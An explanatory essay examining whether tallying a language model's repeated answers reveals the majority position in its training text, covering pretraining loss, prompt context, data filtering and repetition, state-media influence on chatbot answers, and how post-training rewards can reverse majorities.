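# Do a language model's repeated answers show what most of its training text says?

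## What the inference claims, and which majority it is about

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions are based on a very large amount of human writing, so some researchers use the model to find out what that writing contains. They ask it the same question many times, tally or average the answers, and take the result to be the most common position in the writing. On sensitive subjects such as abortion or immigration, they often also compare the result with surveys of public attitudes and treat agreement as a sign that their interpretation is right.

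Whether this is plausible depends on how developers build a model. They begin with a corpus, the collection of text they train it on. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in the corpus, which is a word or part of a word. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example dialogues, human or machine ratings, or rewards. Every public chatbot is a post-trained model. Post-training changes the same internal numbers that hold what the model learned from the corpus. For this reason, Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, rejects the picture some people have of post-training as a filter on top of a neutral core.

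A draw is one answer that the model generates to a given prompt in a fresh session. Two draws can differ because the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each step, and the software picks one partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature 1, the software picks each token with the probability the model gave it. Lower temperatures favor the likely tokens more, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one. Each pick also limits what can follow, so, as *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out, one question can get inconsistent answers on different occasions. The model's answer distribution is the share of each answer over many draws.

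### The argument in steps

Written out, the inference runs like this.

1. The corpus contains positions on a question in certain shares. Suppose that 60% of the text that takes a side is in favour and 40% is against.
2. Pretraining copies those shares into the model's probabilities, so that the model has roughly a 60% chance of answering in favour.
3. Many draws reveal the probabilities, much as many tosses reveal the bias of a coin.
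4. Therefore the commonest answer over many draws is the corpus majority.
5. In support: the commonest answers match known public attitudes, as one would expect if the first four steps were sound.

Step 3 is mostly arithmetic. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), which uses models to predict how American voters will vote, has the simplest version of the tally. The researchers query the model K times about the same voter, with K odd to avoid ties, and record a Democratic vote if more than half the runs predict one. With enough runs, the share of Democratic predictions approaches the model's probability of making that prediction for that prompt at that temperature. The calculation doesn't involve the training text, so only step 2 connects the result to it.

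Step 4 needs only a weaker version of step 2, in which training preserves the order of the shares but not necessarily their sizes. If training turned a 60% majority in the corpus into a 90% chance of answering in favour, the most common answer would still match the majority, although anyone who read 90% as the corpus share would be wrong. The conclusion fails if training changes which answer is most common, and a small distortion can do that when the majority is narrow.

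### Who holds the view

Waldo and Boussard (2024) express this view in *GPTs and Hallucination*. They describe people's trust moving from expert peer review to crowdsourcing on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, and then to chatbots. On their account, a chatbot "generates the most common response based on every question" that anyone has asked online and every answer to it. It completes "grass is" with "green" because those words usually go together, whether or not the grass in question is green. The Decoder summarised the idea in a headline: *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*.

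Their hypothesis was that models reflect the consensus where there is one and where plenty of text exists, and become unreliable on obscure or controversial subjects. To test it they put five prompts to Llama, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Google Gemini:

- a request for two papers on ferroelectric polarization, with citations;
- a request for four uncommon quotations from Barack Obama;
- a request to explain how Vladimir Putin's justifications for invading Ukraine draw on Tolstoy and Dostoevsky;
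- "In three words, climate change is ...";
- "Complete this sentence: Israelis are ...".

They repeated the prompts weekly from 27 March to 29 April 2024, both in one continuous chat and in separate ones. They give no total, but a weekly schedule over that period allows five or six rounds.

The citations were always formatted correctly but were rarely accurate. ChatGPT-3.5 first credited its papers to "John Doe" and "Jane Smith", and some weeks later to real materials scientists who had not written them. Both versions of ChatGPT quoted Obama accurately, while most of Llama's quotations were inaccurate. Gemini referred the user to Google Search every week except one, when it credited Obama with a line by the television host Craig Ferguson. On climate change, Llama once produced "Unstoppable, irreversible, catastrophic", and ChatGPT-4 once included "solvable". When the prompt about Israelis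 came straight after the one about climate change, ChatGPT-3.5 answered it in three words as well, which is a good reason to use a fresh session for every draw.

Waldo and Boussard conclude that their results support their hypothesis, and the accuracy results do fit it. But the results are thin evidence for the inference, because the two researchers judged whether answers were correct and did not tally answers into shares or examine a corpus. They connect an answer to the frequency of text only once, when they remark that "solvable" reflects the wider discussion online, and they give no count. The commercial products also changed during the month as developers added guardrails. Their crowd analogy is harder to apply to abortion or immigration, because their hypothesis predicts trouble on controversial subjects. A model that copies the shares poorly will still preserve the consensus when 95%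 of the text agrees, but it is much more likely to get the majority wrong when writers split 55 to 45.

Others state the frequency claim without mentioning a crowd. Torrielli (2024), in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon*, writes that the representation of viewpoints in language models is "primarily governed by frequency", so majority viewpoints tend to overshadow minority ones. He cites an earlier work for this and does not test it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) makes a stronger claim, which it calls "frequency bias". It says that when a choice of words carries social or ideological connotations, models pick the more frequent option disproportionately often. If this is right, a model's answers overstate the more frequent option's share of the corpus but keep the options in the same order, which is the harmless kind of distortion described above.

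*The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024), a blog post, comes closest to stating step 3 as a method. It says that recovering the shape of the training data should be "as simple as sampling many generations from the model", starting from an empty prompt. The post tested only each model's most likely output, with mixed results. Llama 3 produced a multiple-choice arithmetic exercise, which suggests that its developers included such exercises in pretraining. But a model tuned on a large collection of instructions, code and mathematics produced an article on how to build a birdhouse.

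The most complete example comes from a court. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a federal appeals court considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. For a concurring opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each, each time in a new chat. The thirty answers varied in length and in their examples, but they shared what he called a common core, that restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some device. Newsom likened the exercise to a survey of every living speaker of American English. He reasoned that models train on real people's use of language, and it reassured him that the core matched the dictionaries. His argument includes all five steps of the inference, with dictionaries in place of opinion polls.

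He acknowledged that the experiment was small. A bigger one would still have had the analogy's main weakness, which is that thirty draws from three programs are not equivalent to answers from thirty speakers. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) states that repeated answers cluster tightly when they have good support in the training data and scatter when they are guesses, but that every draw comes from the same model and shares its systematic mistakes. Answers can cluster even when there is nothing to know. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), models given random strings and a forced choice of answers still agreed with one another more often than chance would allow.

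Lin objects to all slogans about "the average of the internet". He argues that a model has no single average answer, because it learns a distribution of continuations for each context, including rare ones. A user sees a sample from that distribution, which depends on the prompt, the temperature and the model's post-training. The objection doesn't rule out the inference, but anyone who draws it must name the context in which the majority is supposed to hold.

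### The public, the corpus and the model

Much of the confusion comes from switching between three distributions without saying so. The first is of opinions among people, which a survey estimates by counting each respondent once. The second is of positions in the training text, where a person may be counted ten thousand times or not at all. The third is of a model's answers to a repeated question.

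*Speciesism in AI* (2025) found that models often treat discrimination against animals, especially farmed animals, as morally acceptable. Its conclusion suggests that this "likely reflects the values and blind spots of the human societies" from which the systems learn. This is a typical inference from a model's answers to society's views that skips the training corpus. An earlier paper, *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024), did examine a pretraining corpus and found speciesist language there, as well as speciesist behaviour in models. It calls the relation between the two "obvious". Finding speciesism in both makes a link likely, but it does not establish that speciesist views are as common in the corpus as in the models' answers.

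Public opinion can differ from what most of a corpus says simply because some people write a great deal and most write little. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) contrasts the corpora that terminologists build, ideally to strict standards of representativeness, with the training data of the major commercial models, which is unbalanced across genres and subjects, largely English, and undisclosed in its exact composition. Torrielli notes that women make up less than 15% of the contributors to Wikipedia, a common source of such data. Researchers usually have to guess even how much relevant text there is. For example, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) tests models on abortion and immigration partly because there are "presumably" plenty of texts on those issues for models to train on.

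A model's answers can also differ from majority opinion. *MillStone* (2025) reports that, on average, several models opposed the death penalty 82% of the time and took the "pro" side on vegetarianism 100% of the time. Most people eat meat, so the vegetarianism figure is unlikely to reflect public opinion. It also seems at odds with the tolerance for harm to farmed animals that *Speciesism in AI* found.

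Step 5 does not involve the corpus. Its best-known precursor is *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which gave GPT-3 thousands of backstories from real survey participants and found that its answers followed the response patterns of many American subgroups. The paper called this property "algorithmic fidelity". It compared a model with a public, and later comparisons of that kind have had mixed results, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026). The prompts in such work can name the public as the target. For example, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for the opinion of "an individual selected at random" from a given group in the United States. A good answer to that prompt is an estimate about people, and it could be accurate even if most of the corpus expressed the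 opposite opinion.

### One corpus, several majorities

Even if someone could read the entire corpus, the majority would depend on what they counted. In an invented corpus of 1,000 documents, 900 take no position on a proposed new tax. Sixty are forum posts of 100 words each, by 60 different people, all in favour. The other 40 are articles of 1,000 words each, all against, and four authors wrote all 40.

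| Unit of counting | In favour | Against | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents that take a position | 60 | 40 | In favour (60%) |
| Authors who take a position | 60 | 4 | In favour (94%) |
| Words in documents that take a position | 6,000 | 40,000 | Against (87%) |
| All documents | 60 | 40 | Neither; 90% take no position |

It is reasonable to count a majority by author, document or word. Counting authors comes closest to a poll, and counting documents matches what a search engine would return. Counting words reflects pretraining, which proceeds token by token, so a long article supplies more training material than a short post. "Corpus majority" here means the position taken by more than half of the corpus text that takes a position, and the term is incomplete without a unit.

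Lin's point about context also applies to this example, where every post is in favour and every article is against. A base model that had learned the corpus perfectly would express support if the prompt looked like a forum thread and opposition if it looked like the opening of an article. Repeated draws would be nearly unanimous for each prompt, but the two answers would contradict each other.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as vegetables and trees, and checked how frequent each answer is in general word lists. The models' most common answer was also the most frequent word among the answers given in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet "carrot" made up 92% of the vegetable answers. This is evidence against the simple rule that models return the most frequent word. It is weaker evidence against the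 inference, because general word lists don't measure frequency in the models' own training text, and because the relevant count would be how often "carrot" appears when somebody is naming a vegetable, which may produce a different ranking.

Leaving out the 900 silent documents, as pollsters often leave out the "don't knows", can miss attitudes that the writers hold but don't state. Someone who writes a recipe for roast chicken takes no position on whether people may eat animals, but plainly assumes that they may. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue against Newsom's reasoning that a model asked what a phrase means probably draws more on what people have written about language, such as dictionary entries, than on how they use it. A model asked about the ethics of meat may likewise draw on the small body of text in which people argue about the subject,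 and not on the recipes.

Models may also take no side on an issue. *IssueBench* (2025) collected five responses per prompt at temperature 1 and counted a model as having a majority stance if at least half of its responses agreed. GPT-4o-mini had a majority stance on 180 of 212 issues, but it was positive or negative on only 111. On the ethics of abortion, the model almost always wrote neutral text. A researcher who applied step 4 literally would conclude that most of the training text on abortion is neutral, but training the model to be neutral after pretraining would explain the responses at least as well.

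### Majority, largest minority and mean

"Averaging the answers" can mean counting them or taking the mean of a score, and the two can give different positions. Suppose the invented corpus is scored on a seven-point scale, with the 60 posts at 7 (strongly in favour) and the 40 articles at 1 (strongly against). The mean over documents is (60 × 7 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 4.6, just on the favourable side of the midpoint, and weighting by words moves it to about 1.8. No document in the corpus takes either position. Likewise, a model that answers 7 in sixty draws and 1 in forty has a mean of 4.6, although it never gives a lukewarm answer.

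When there are more than two positions, none may have a majority. Survey questions on abortion, for example, often offer a range of answers from "never" to "always." Suppose that of 100 documents, 15 support never permitting abortion, 20 support permitting it only after rape or incest or to save the woman's life, 25 support also permitting it in other cases of established need, and 40 support always permitting it. "Always" is the most common position and would probably be the most common answer from a model that reproduced these shares. But it is not the majority position, because 60 of the 100 documents support some restriction. If the question were only whether to restrict abortion, the same corpus would have a majority in favor of restrictions.

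A majority verdict also omits the margin. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* records the same vote whether 51 or all 101 of the predictions are Democratic. The researchers therefore also record the larger of the two shares, which ranges from one half when the predictions split evenly to 1 when they all agree. This share matters a good deal for the inference from answers to corpus, because a lead of one prediction in 101 could easily arise by chance and be reversed in a fresh set.

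## Why text frequencies should appear in the answers, and what distorts them

Step 2 of the inference is the claim that pretraining makes the model's probability for each position match that position's share of the corpus. The argument for it is mathematical and starts from the quantity that pretraining minimises.

### The loss is lowest at the true shares

At each step of pretraining, the software computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the corpus, called the cross-entropy.

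Suppose the words "The new tax is" occur many times in a corpus, and that "fair" follows 70% of the time and "unfair" 30% of the time. If the model gives "fair" a probability of q and "unfair" the rest, its average loss at this point is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, and the curve rises on either side of that point. So the model does best when its probability for "fair" equals the word's frequency in the text.

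| Model's split between "fair" and "unfair" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 |
| 70/30 | 0.611 |
| 75/25 | 0.617 |
| 90/10 | 0.765 |
| 99/1 | 1.389 |
| 100/0 | Infinite |

A model that put all its probability on the most common word would do worst of all, because it would give none to a word that appears three times in ten. For any number of possible continuations, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. This is because cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the text, which the model cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those frequencies and is zero only when the two are equal.

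This counts against the "frequency bias" that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* attributes to models. The pretraining loss doesn't reward exaggerating how often the more frequent option appears. If a model does exaggerate it, the cause is more likely to be a low temperature, post-training or imperfect learning.

The argument is weaker for narrow majorities because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point. In the table, a model that answers 75/25 has a loss only 0.006 above the minimum. If the text splits 52 to 48 and the model answers 48 to 52, it gets the majority backwards, but its loss is only about 0.003 above the minimum. Real models have limited capacity and never reach the minimum everywhere, so there is good reason to expect a 90% majority in the text to remain a majority in the answers, and much less reason to expect it of a 52% majority.

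### From single tokens to whole answers

Most answers are longer than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The probability of a position on a question is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that express it. A model with perfect next-token probabilities would therefore have perfect probabilities for positions too. Real models' next-token probabilities are only approximately right, and it isn't obvious that their probabilities for positions are also approximately right.

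Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this with general-knowledge and mathematics questions. They sampled many answers to each question at temperature 1, used another model to group answers with the same meaning (such as "Paris" and "It's Paris"), and treated the share of answers with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, so when the most common meaning made up about 70% of the answers, it was correct about 70% of the time.

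Their explanation extends the argument from the loss. Suppose a model's most common answers made up 70% of the draws but were right only 60% of the time. Moving some probability away from those answers would lower the loss, and training should make such an easy improvement. For this to work, the model must in effect be able to predict what its answer will mean before it starts writing. As the explanation predicts, calibration was unreliable in post-trained models and in base models that reasoned at length before answering.

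This is good evidence that repeated draws from a base model reflect more than habits of wording. But calibration is an average over many questions. A model could give 70% to one answer that should get 90% and to another that should get 50%, and still look perfectly calibrated. Inferring what most of the training text says requires the share of answers to be right for one particular question, and a question about abortion has no answer key to check it against.

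Errors can also build up over a long answer. During training, a model makes each prediction from real text, but in use it predicts from what it has just written. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that this causes errors to accumulate, and cites earlier work in which the unpredictability of generated text matched the loss at the start of a passage but grew too high as the passage went on. Other things being equal, a one-sentence answer should stay closer to the training distribution than an essay.

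### The shares belong to a prompt

The loss is lowest when the model matches the text in each context separately. For a context x, the best probability of an answer is its share among the continuations of x in the corpus, p(answer | x). The share in the corpus as a whole is a weighted average of these:

p(answer) = Σ p(x) · p(answer | x)

where p(x) is the fraction of the relevant text that has context x. Repeating one prompt estimates one term of the sum, however many times the researcher repeats it.

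The balance of views in all the training text can easily differ from the balance in the kind of text a prompt resembles. Suppose forum threads make up 50% of the text about a tax and are 80% in favour, news reports make up 30% and are 40% in favour, and opinion columns make up 20% and are 30% in favour. Overall, 58% of the text is in favour (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3), but a prompt that reads like an opinion column should get answers that are 70% against.

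Often the researcher's exact prompt doesn't occur in the corpus. The derivation does not cover this case, because training never measured the model's loss on that prompt. The answer instead depends on how the model generalises from text that resembles the prompt. The model may give answers in the same proportions as similar passages do, but training determines which passages it treats as similar, without anyone choosing them.

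Studies of factual recall show that a fact's frequency in the training text and the wording of the question both affect whether a model recalls it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models more reliably recall facts that occur more often in the corpus, including within individual languages. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect for facts that occurred more than a thousand times. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the largest version of GPT-2 gave the answer it should have memorised for about 6% of questions on the least mentioned countries and 55% on the most mentioned, while the smallest version showed no such rise. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that recall also depends heavily on the template of the question. These studies test whether a model can produce a fact at all, rather than which of two rival positions it produces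 more often.

The survey also reports that training on the sentence "A robin is a bird" did not make a model more likely to accept "Robins can fly". If opinions behave the same way, training on recipes for roast chicken may do little to make a model say that eating meat is acceptable.

*The One-Word Census* roughly tests whether models give answers in proportion to their frequency. If models had picked from the pool of answers in proportion to how common each word is in general, the favourite answer in a category would have taken 12% of the total on average. It took 63%. More common words did tend to get more answers, but the correlation within a category was only about 0.30. The gap between 12% and 63% is weak evidence against the argument from the loss, because general word lists are a poor guide to the training text and most of the models were post-trained. Where the study could compare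 stages of training, the largest move towards the shared favourites came with post-training on example dialogues.

### What happens when the text disagrees with itself

A cleaner test is to write a corpus in which two claims conflict at known frequencies, train a model on it and compare the model's answers with those frequencies. Experiments of this kind suggest that a model roughly reproduces the frequencies when both sides are internally consistent. They also show two ways a claim can become more or less common in the answers without any change in how often it appears in the corpus.

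Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on worked mathematical problems. In the main experiments, every problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions all followed a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. An 86-million-parameter model assigned the correct solution 48.8% of the probability it divided between the two, or 49.3% where the solutions were equally long. In a related experiment with models of up to 3 billion parameters, the correct solution's share was between 49% and 51%. The models reproduced the 50/50 split almost exactly, with no tendency to favour the truth. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, which left the correct solution with 56%.

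Scattered errors did worse. When each wrong solution contained its own random mistake, the correct solution got 59% of the probability at 86 million parameters, although it still made up half of the text. Krestnikov then added more wrong solutions per problem:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Correct share of the text | Correct share of the model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% |
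| 2 | 33% | 45% |
| 4 | 20% | 36% |

Errors were still the majority in the last two rows, but by a smaller margin than in the text. A similar effect for opinions would favour a camp whose members all say the same thing over a camp whose members disagree for many unrelated reasons. It is unclear whether such an effect exists, since moral and political positions differ from arithmetic in almost every relevant way.

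For uneven splits between two consistent rules, the evidence is less direct. When the false rule accounted for 60%, 70% and 80% of the solutions, models of only 3.5 million parameters ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72%, 85% and 90% of test pairs. These percentages count problems and don't measure how much probability each solution received, so the 72% doesn't show that the models exaggerated the 60% majority. A model that had copied a 60/40 split exactly would have ranked the majority solution first every time, but these models ranked the minority solution first in 28% of problems at 60/40 and about 10% at 80/20. Each problem in the training text came with only one of the two solutions, so the models had to apply the proportions across problems, much as a chatbot must with a question it has never seen. Larger models may do better, but in these models the general tendency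 followed the majority while the answers to individual questions often did not, and people usually want to infer what the training text says about an individual question.

Krestnikov also points out that comparing the correct answer with each error separately can mislead. If the correct answer has one form with 50% of the probability, and ten different errors have 5% each, the correct answer is more likely than any single error, but the model is just as likely to give an error as the correct answer. Counting repeated answers by their wording can mislead in the same way. If 40% of the answers oppose a tax and all call it "unfair", while the 60% that support it are split evenly among "fair", "overdue" and "sensible", the most common word is "unfair" even though most answers support the tax. The answers therefore need to be grouped by position before being counted.

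The style of the text can also affect which claim a model favours, even when conflicting claims appear equally often. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of biographical details for each. Five biographies in one style gave the first set, and five in another style gave the second. After further training on these texts, Llama 2 7B gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 64% of test statements. It favoured newspaper style over social media style in 61%, and correctly spelled text over poorly spelled text in 60%. Pythia, another openly available model, favoured newspaper style over social media style in 77%.

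Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with the rest of their training text. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers and made one group agree with most of the other biographies. The model then favoured that group's version of other people's lives, even though each version appeared only once. They could also cancel or reverse the preference for newspaper style by changing how often novels agreed with the rest of the text.

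A claim's weight therefore depends partly on the track record of the kind of text that contains it. The experiments used invented facts and added the conflicts after pretraining, and Li and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to real data. If they do carry over, 40 newspaper articles on one side of an argument could outweigh 60 forum posts on the other, for reasons unrelated to their number or length.

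Step 3 of the inference requires the model to still give a minority claim some probability, since otherwise repeated draws can't reveal it. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the pretraining of four models on biographies of invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as a university. The researchers compared these models with others that had seen only one version. In GPT-2 XL, both kinds of model became steadily more certain of the next word through most of the layers. In the last few layers, the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain again, as probability moved to the rival answer. The other three models showed the same pattern.

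### Developers reweight the text before training

The frequencies a model can copy are those of the text as it appears in training, after developers have filtered, repeated and rewritten what they collected.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a training run in unusual detail. Its corpus contains about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Two of its sources had already been filtered by automatic classifiers, one of which scored pages for educational quality. Each of the two had also been deduplicated separately, but the developers did not look for duplicates across them, so a page that appears in both counts twice.

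Other developers repeat text on purpose. *K2-V2* (2025) describes first removing duplicates from the whole collection so that any repetition would be "a design choice, not an accident". It then recommends repeating documents according to signs of quality, such as how many years a page has stayed online. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained on more than 30 trillion tokens from a pool of about 27 trillion distinct ones, so some text must have been repeated. The developers concluded that they had repeated their most valued sources too much when training the earlier model.

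Such decisions can reverse a majority. In the earlier example, 60 forum posts favour a tax and 40 articles oppose it. If a quality filter keeps 30% of the posts and 90% of the articles, 18 posts and 36 articles remain. If training then goes through the articles three times and the posts once, the training text contains, counting repeats, 108 documents against the tax and 18 in favour. A 60% majority in favour on the web has become an 86% majority against in training, although nobody selected documents for their view of the tax. The filter rates are invented, but there is no reason to expect a classifier that looks for educational text to treat forum threads and articles alike, and people who write in different places often hold different opinions.

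A growing share of the text is machine-generated. For the models in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The training mixes contained 10 and 20 trillion tokens. If the larger mix included all the synthetic text, about 40% of that mix was synthetic. *K2-V2* used another company's post-trained model to write about 950 billion words of questions and answers based on existing documents.

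Rephrasing a document repeats its position in different words, which makes the copies hard for duplicate filters to catch. It may also change the position. A post-trained model that softens opinions when it talks to users could also soften them when it rewrites a page, and the next model would learn the softened version as if people had written it. Chatbot output that users post on web pages has a similar effect. *The One-Word Census* cites earlier findings that when models train on other models' output, the rare parts of the distribution disappear first. For opinions, those would be the positions of small minorities.

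The phrase "what most of the training text says" could therefore refer to the web, to the text left after filtering, or to the text used in training, with every repetition counted. The argument from the loss applies only to the last.

### State media in the training text

The strongest evidence that the makeup of a corpus changes a model's political answers comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Five of its six studies are about China. The paper follows text written or selected by the Chinese state from an open corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots.

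Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of web pages, for long stretches of wording that also appeared in what they call state-coordinated media. Their media collection consisted of about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. Of the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, 3.1 million (1.64%) matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

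CulturaX's creators had already removed duplicates from it, but many copies of the scripts remained because the same passages appeared on different pages among different advertisements and comments. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so excluding official addresses would have missed most of the state media text.

Developers of commercial models don't publish their corpora, so the researchers tested for the same text indirectly. They gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The scripts were therefore probably in their training text too.

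To find out what such text does to a model, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, one for each of these sets of documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- articles from state-controlled media without a script, on similar topics and from the same years;
- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without any matches to state-coordinated media.

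Each version then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked the models 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training, and judged whether it was more favourable to the Chinese government. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, a model's answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also pushed answers in this direction, but less strongly.

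For example, when asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The version whose training added 64,000 ordinary web pages gave the same answer. The version with unscripted state news answered that China is not an autocracy and described a hybrid system, and the version with scripted news answered that China is a democratic country. The effect of state news was strongest in Chinese but also appeared in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some characters or tokens with Chinese.

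Because the models differed only in their extra text, the experiment is causal evidence that text changes answers. It doesn't show that views appear in the answers in the same proportions as in the text. The 80% is the proportion of comparisons in which one answer was more favourable, perhaps only slightly, so it can't be compared with a percentage of documents. The experiment also exaggerates the articles' influence relative to ordinary pretraining, because the model saw them last and later examples tend to have a stronger effect. A document's influence depends on when the model sees it as well as how often. Commercial developers use this effect when they save favoured sources for the end of training. The Trinity models, for instance, were trained in three phases that moved towards higher-quality and more specialised text.

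Waight and colleagues could only compare the commercial models' answers across languages. If a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. When a model judged the pairs, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 72.6% of cases for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The result also held for questions real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

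The last study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language. The lower a country's press freedom score, the more the models tended to favour its government in the local language compared with English. In countries with a free press, the local-language answers were about the same or slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and people under censorship may also write more favourably about their governments without following a script. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, and it did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China rather than the country itself. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat several of the tests with newer models.

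As the researchers acknowledge, no single study here settles the matter, and what commercial developers do after pretraining could also produce differences between languages. But the combined evidence is persuasive. The text is in an open corpus, commercial models can complete it, adding it to a model's training data changes the model's answers, and commercial models behave as one would expect if it had changed theirs.

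The findings partly support inferring a corpus majority from a model's answers, since they confirm that answers respond to the training text. But a majority of documents can come from a minority of authors. For example, 24 of 100 documents about a political leader might repeat one government script that praises the leader. The other 76 all have different authors, and 8 are favourable, 12 are critical and 56 take no position. Of the 44 documents that take a position, 32 (73%) are favourable. If the script is counted only once, 9 of 21 are favourable. A model that reproduced the document shares perfectly would give favourable answers in 73% of the cases where it took a position, and its repeated answers would not reveal that 24 of the 32 favourable documents came from a single author.

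## Choosing the model, before or after post-training

The argument from the loss covers only base models, because only pretraining penalises a model for departing from the frequencies in the corpus. Post-training usually starts with more next-token prediction, on example dialogues. The loss is then lowest when the model matches the frequencies in those dialogues, which developers write or select. If the example answers take no side on abortion, a model that learns them perfectly will take no side either, whatever the pretraining corpus contains. In later stages, the model's answers receive ratings or rewards, and training raises the average score, which can be high without the model matching any set of frequencies.

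Many people who draw the inference use a chatbot. All thirty of Judge Newsom's answers, for instance, came from post-trained models. Such answers can show what most of the training text says only if post-training did not change which answer the model gives most often.

### What a reward does to a 60/40 split

In the standard form of reward training, the software looks for the model that maximises

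average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the model that entered this stage. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets its strength. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that exactly one distribution over a finite set of answers is best by this measure:

new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

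Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z, which shows that training multiplies the odds between the two answers by exp(difference in reward / β). "Base probability" is a simplification, because the old model has often been through the dialogue stage already.

Suppose a base model supports a new tax in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. If both answers earn the same reward, the split stays at 60/40. If opposing answers earn β more reward, their weight grows from 0.40 to 0.40 × 2.72 = 1.09, while the weight of supporting answers stays at 0.60. After rescaling, the split is about 36/64, so most answers now oppose the tax. An advantage of 0.41β would produce a tie. β is small when the penalty is weak, so a slight preference among the raters can then reverse the majority.

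Post-training can reverse the majority even if the raters don't care about the tax. Suppose that of every 100 base-model answers, 50 are blunt and in favour, 10 are measured and in favour, 10 are blunt and against, and 30 are measured and against. Raters prefer a measured tone and give it one β more reward, which multiplies a measured answer's weight by about 2.72. They do this whichever side the answer takes, so someone checking the ratings for political bias would find none. The weights become 50 + 10 × 2.72 = 77 in favour and 10 + 30 × 2.72 = 92 against, so a 60% majority in favour becomes a 54% majority against.

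Post-training can also sharpen a distribution, which means raising each probability to a power above 1 and rescaling. Lowering the temperature has the same effect on a single choice. With an exponent of 3, the 60/40 split becomes 0.216 to 0.064, or 77/23 after rescaling, so the majority answer stays the same but its share grows.

| Base model's split | After sharpening with exponent 3 | After the minority answer gains one β | Minority advantage that produces a tie |
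|---|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 56/44 | 28/72 | 0.08β |
| 60/40 | 77/23 | 36/64 | 0.41β |
| 75/25 | 96/4 | 52/48 | 1.10β |
| 90/10 | 99.9/0.1 | 77/23 | 2.20β |

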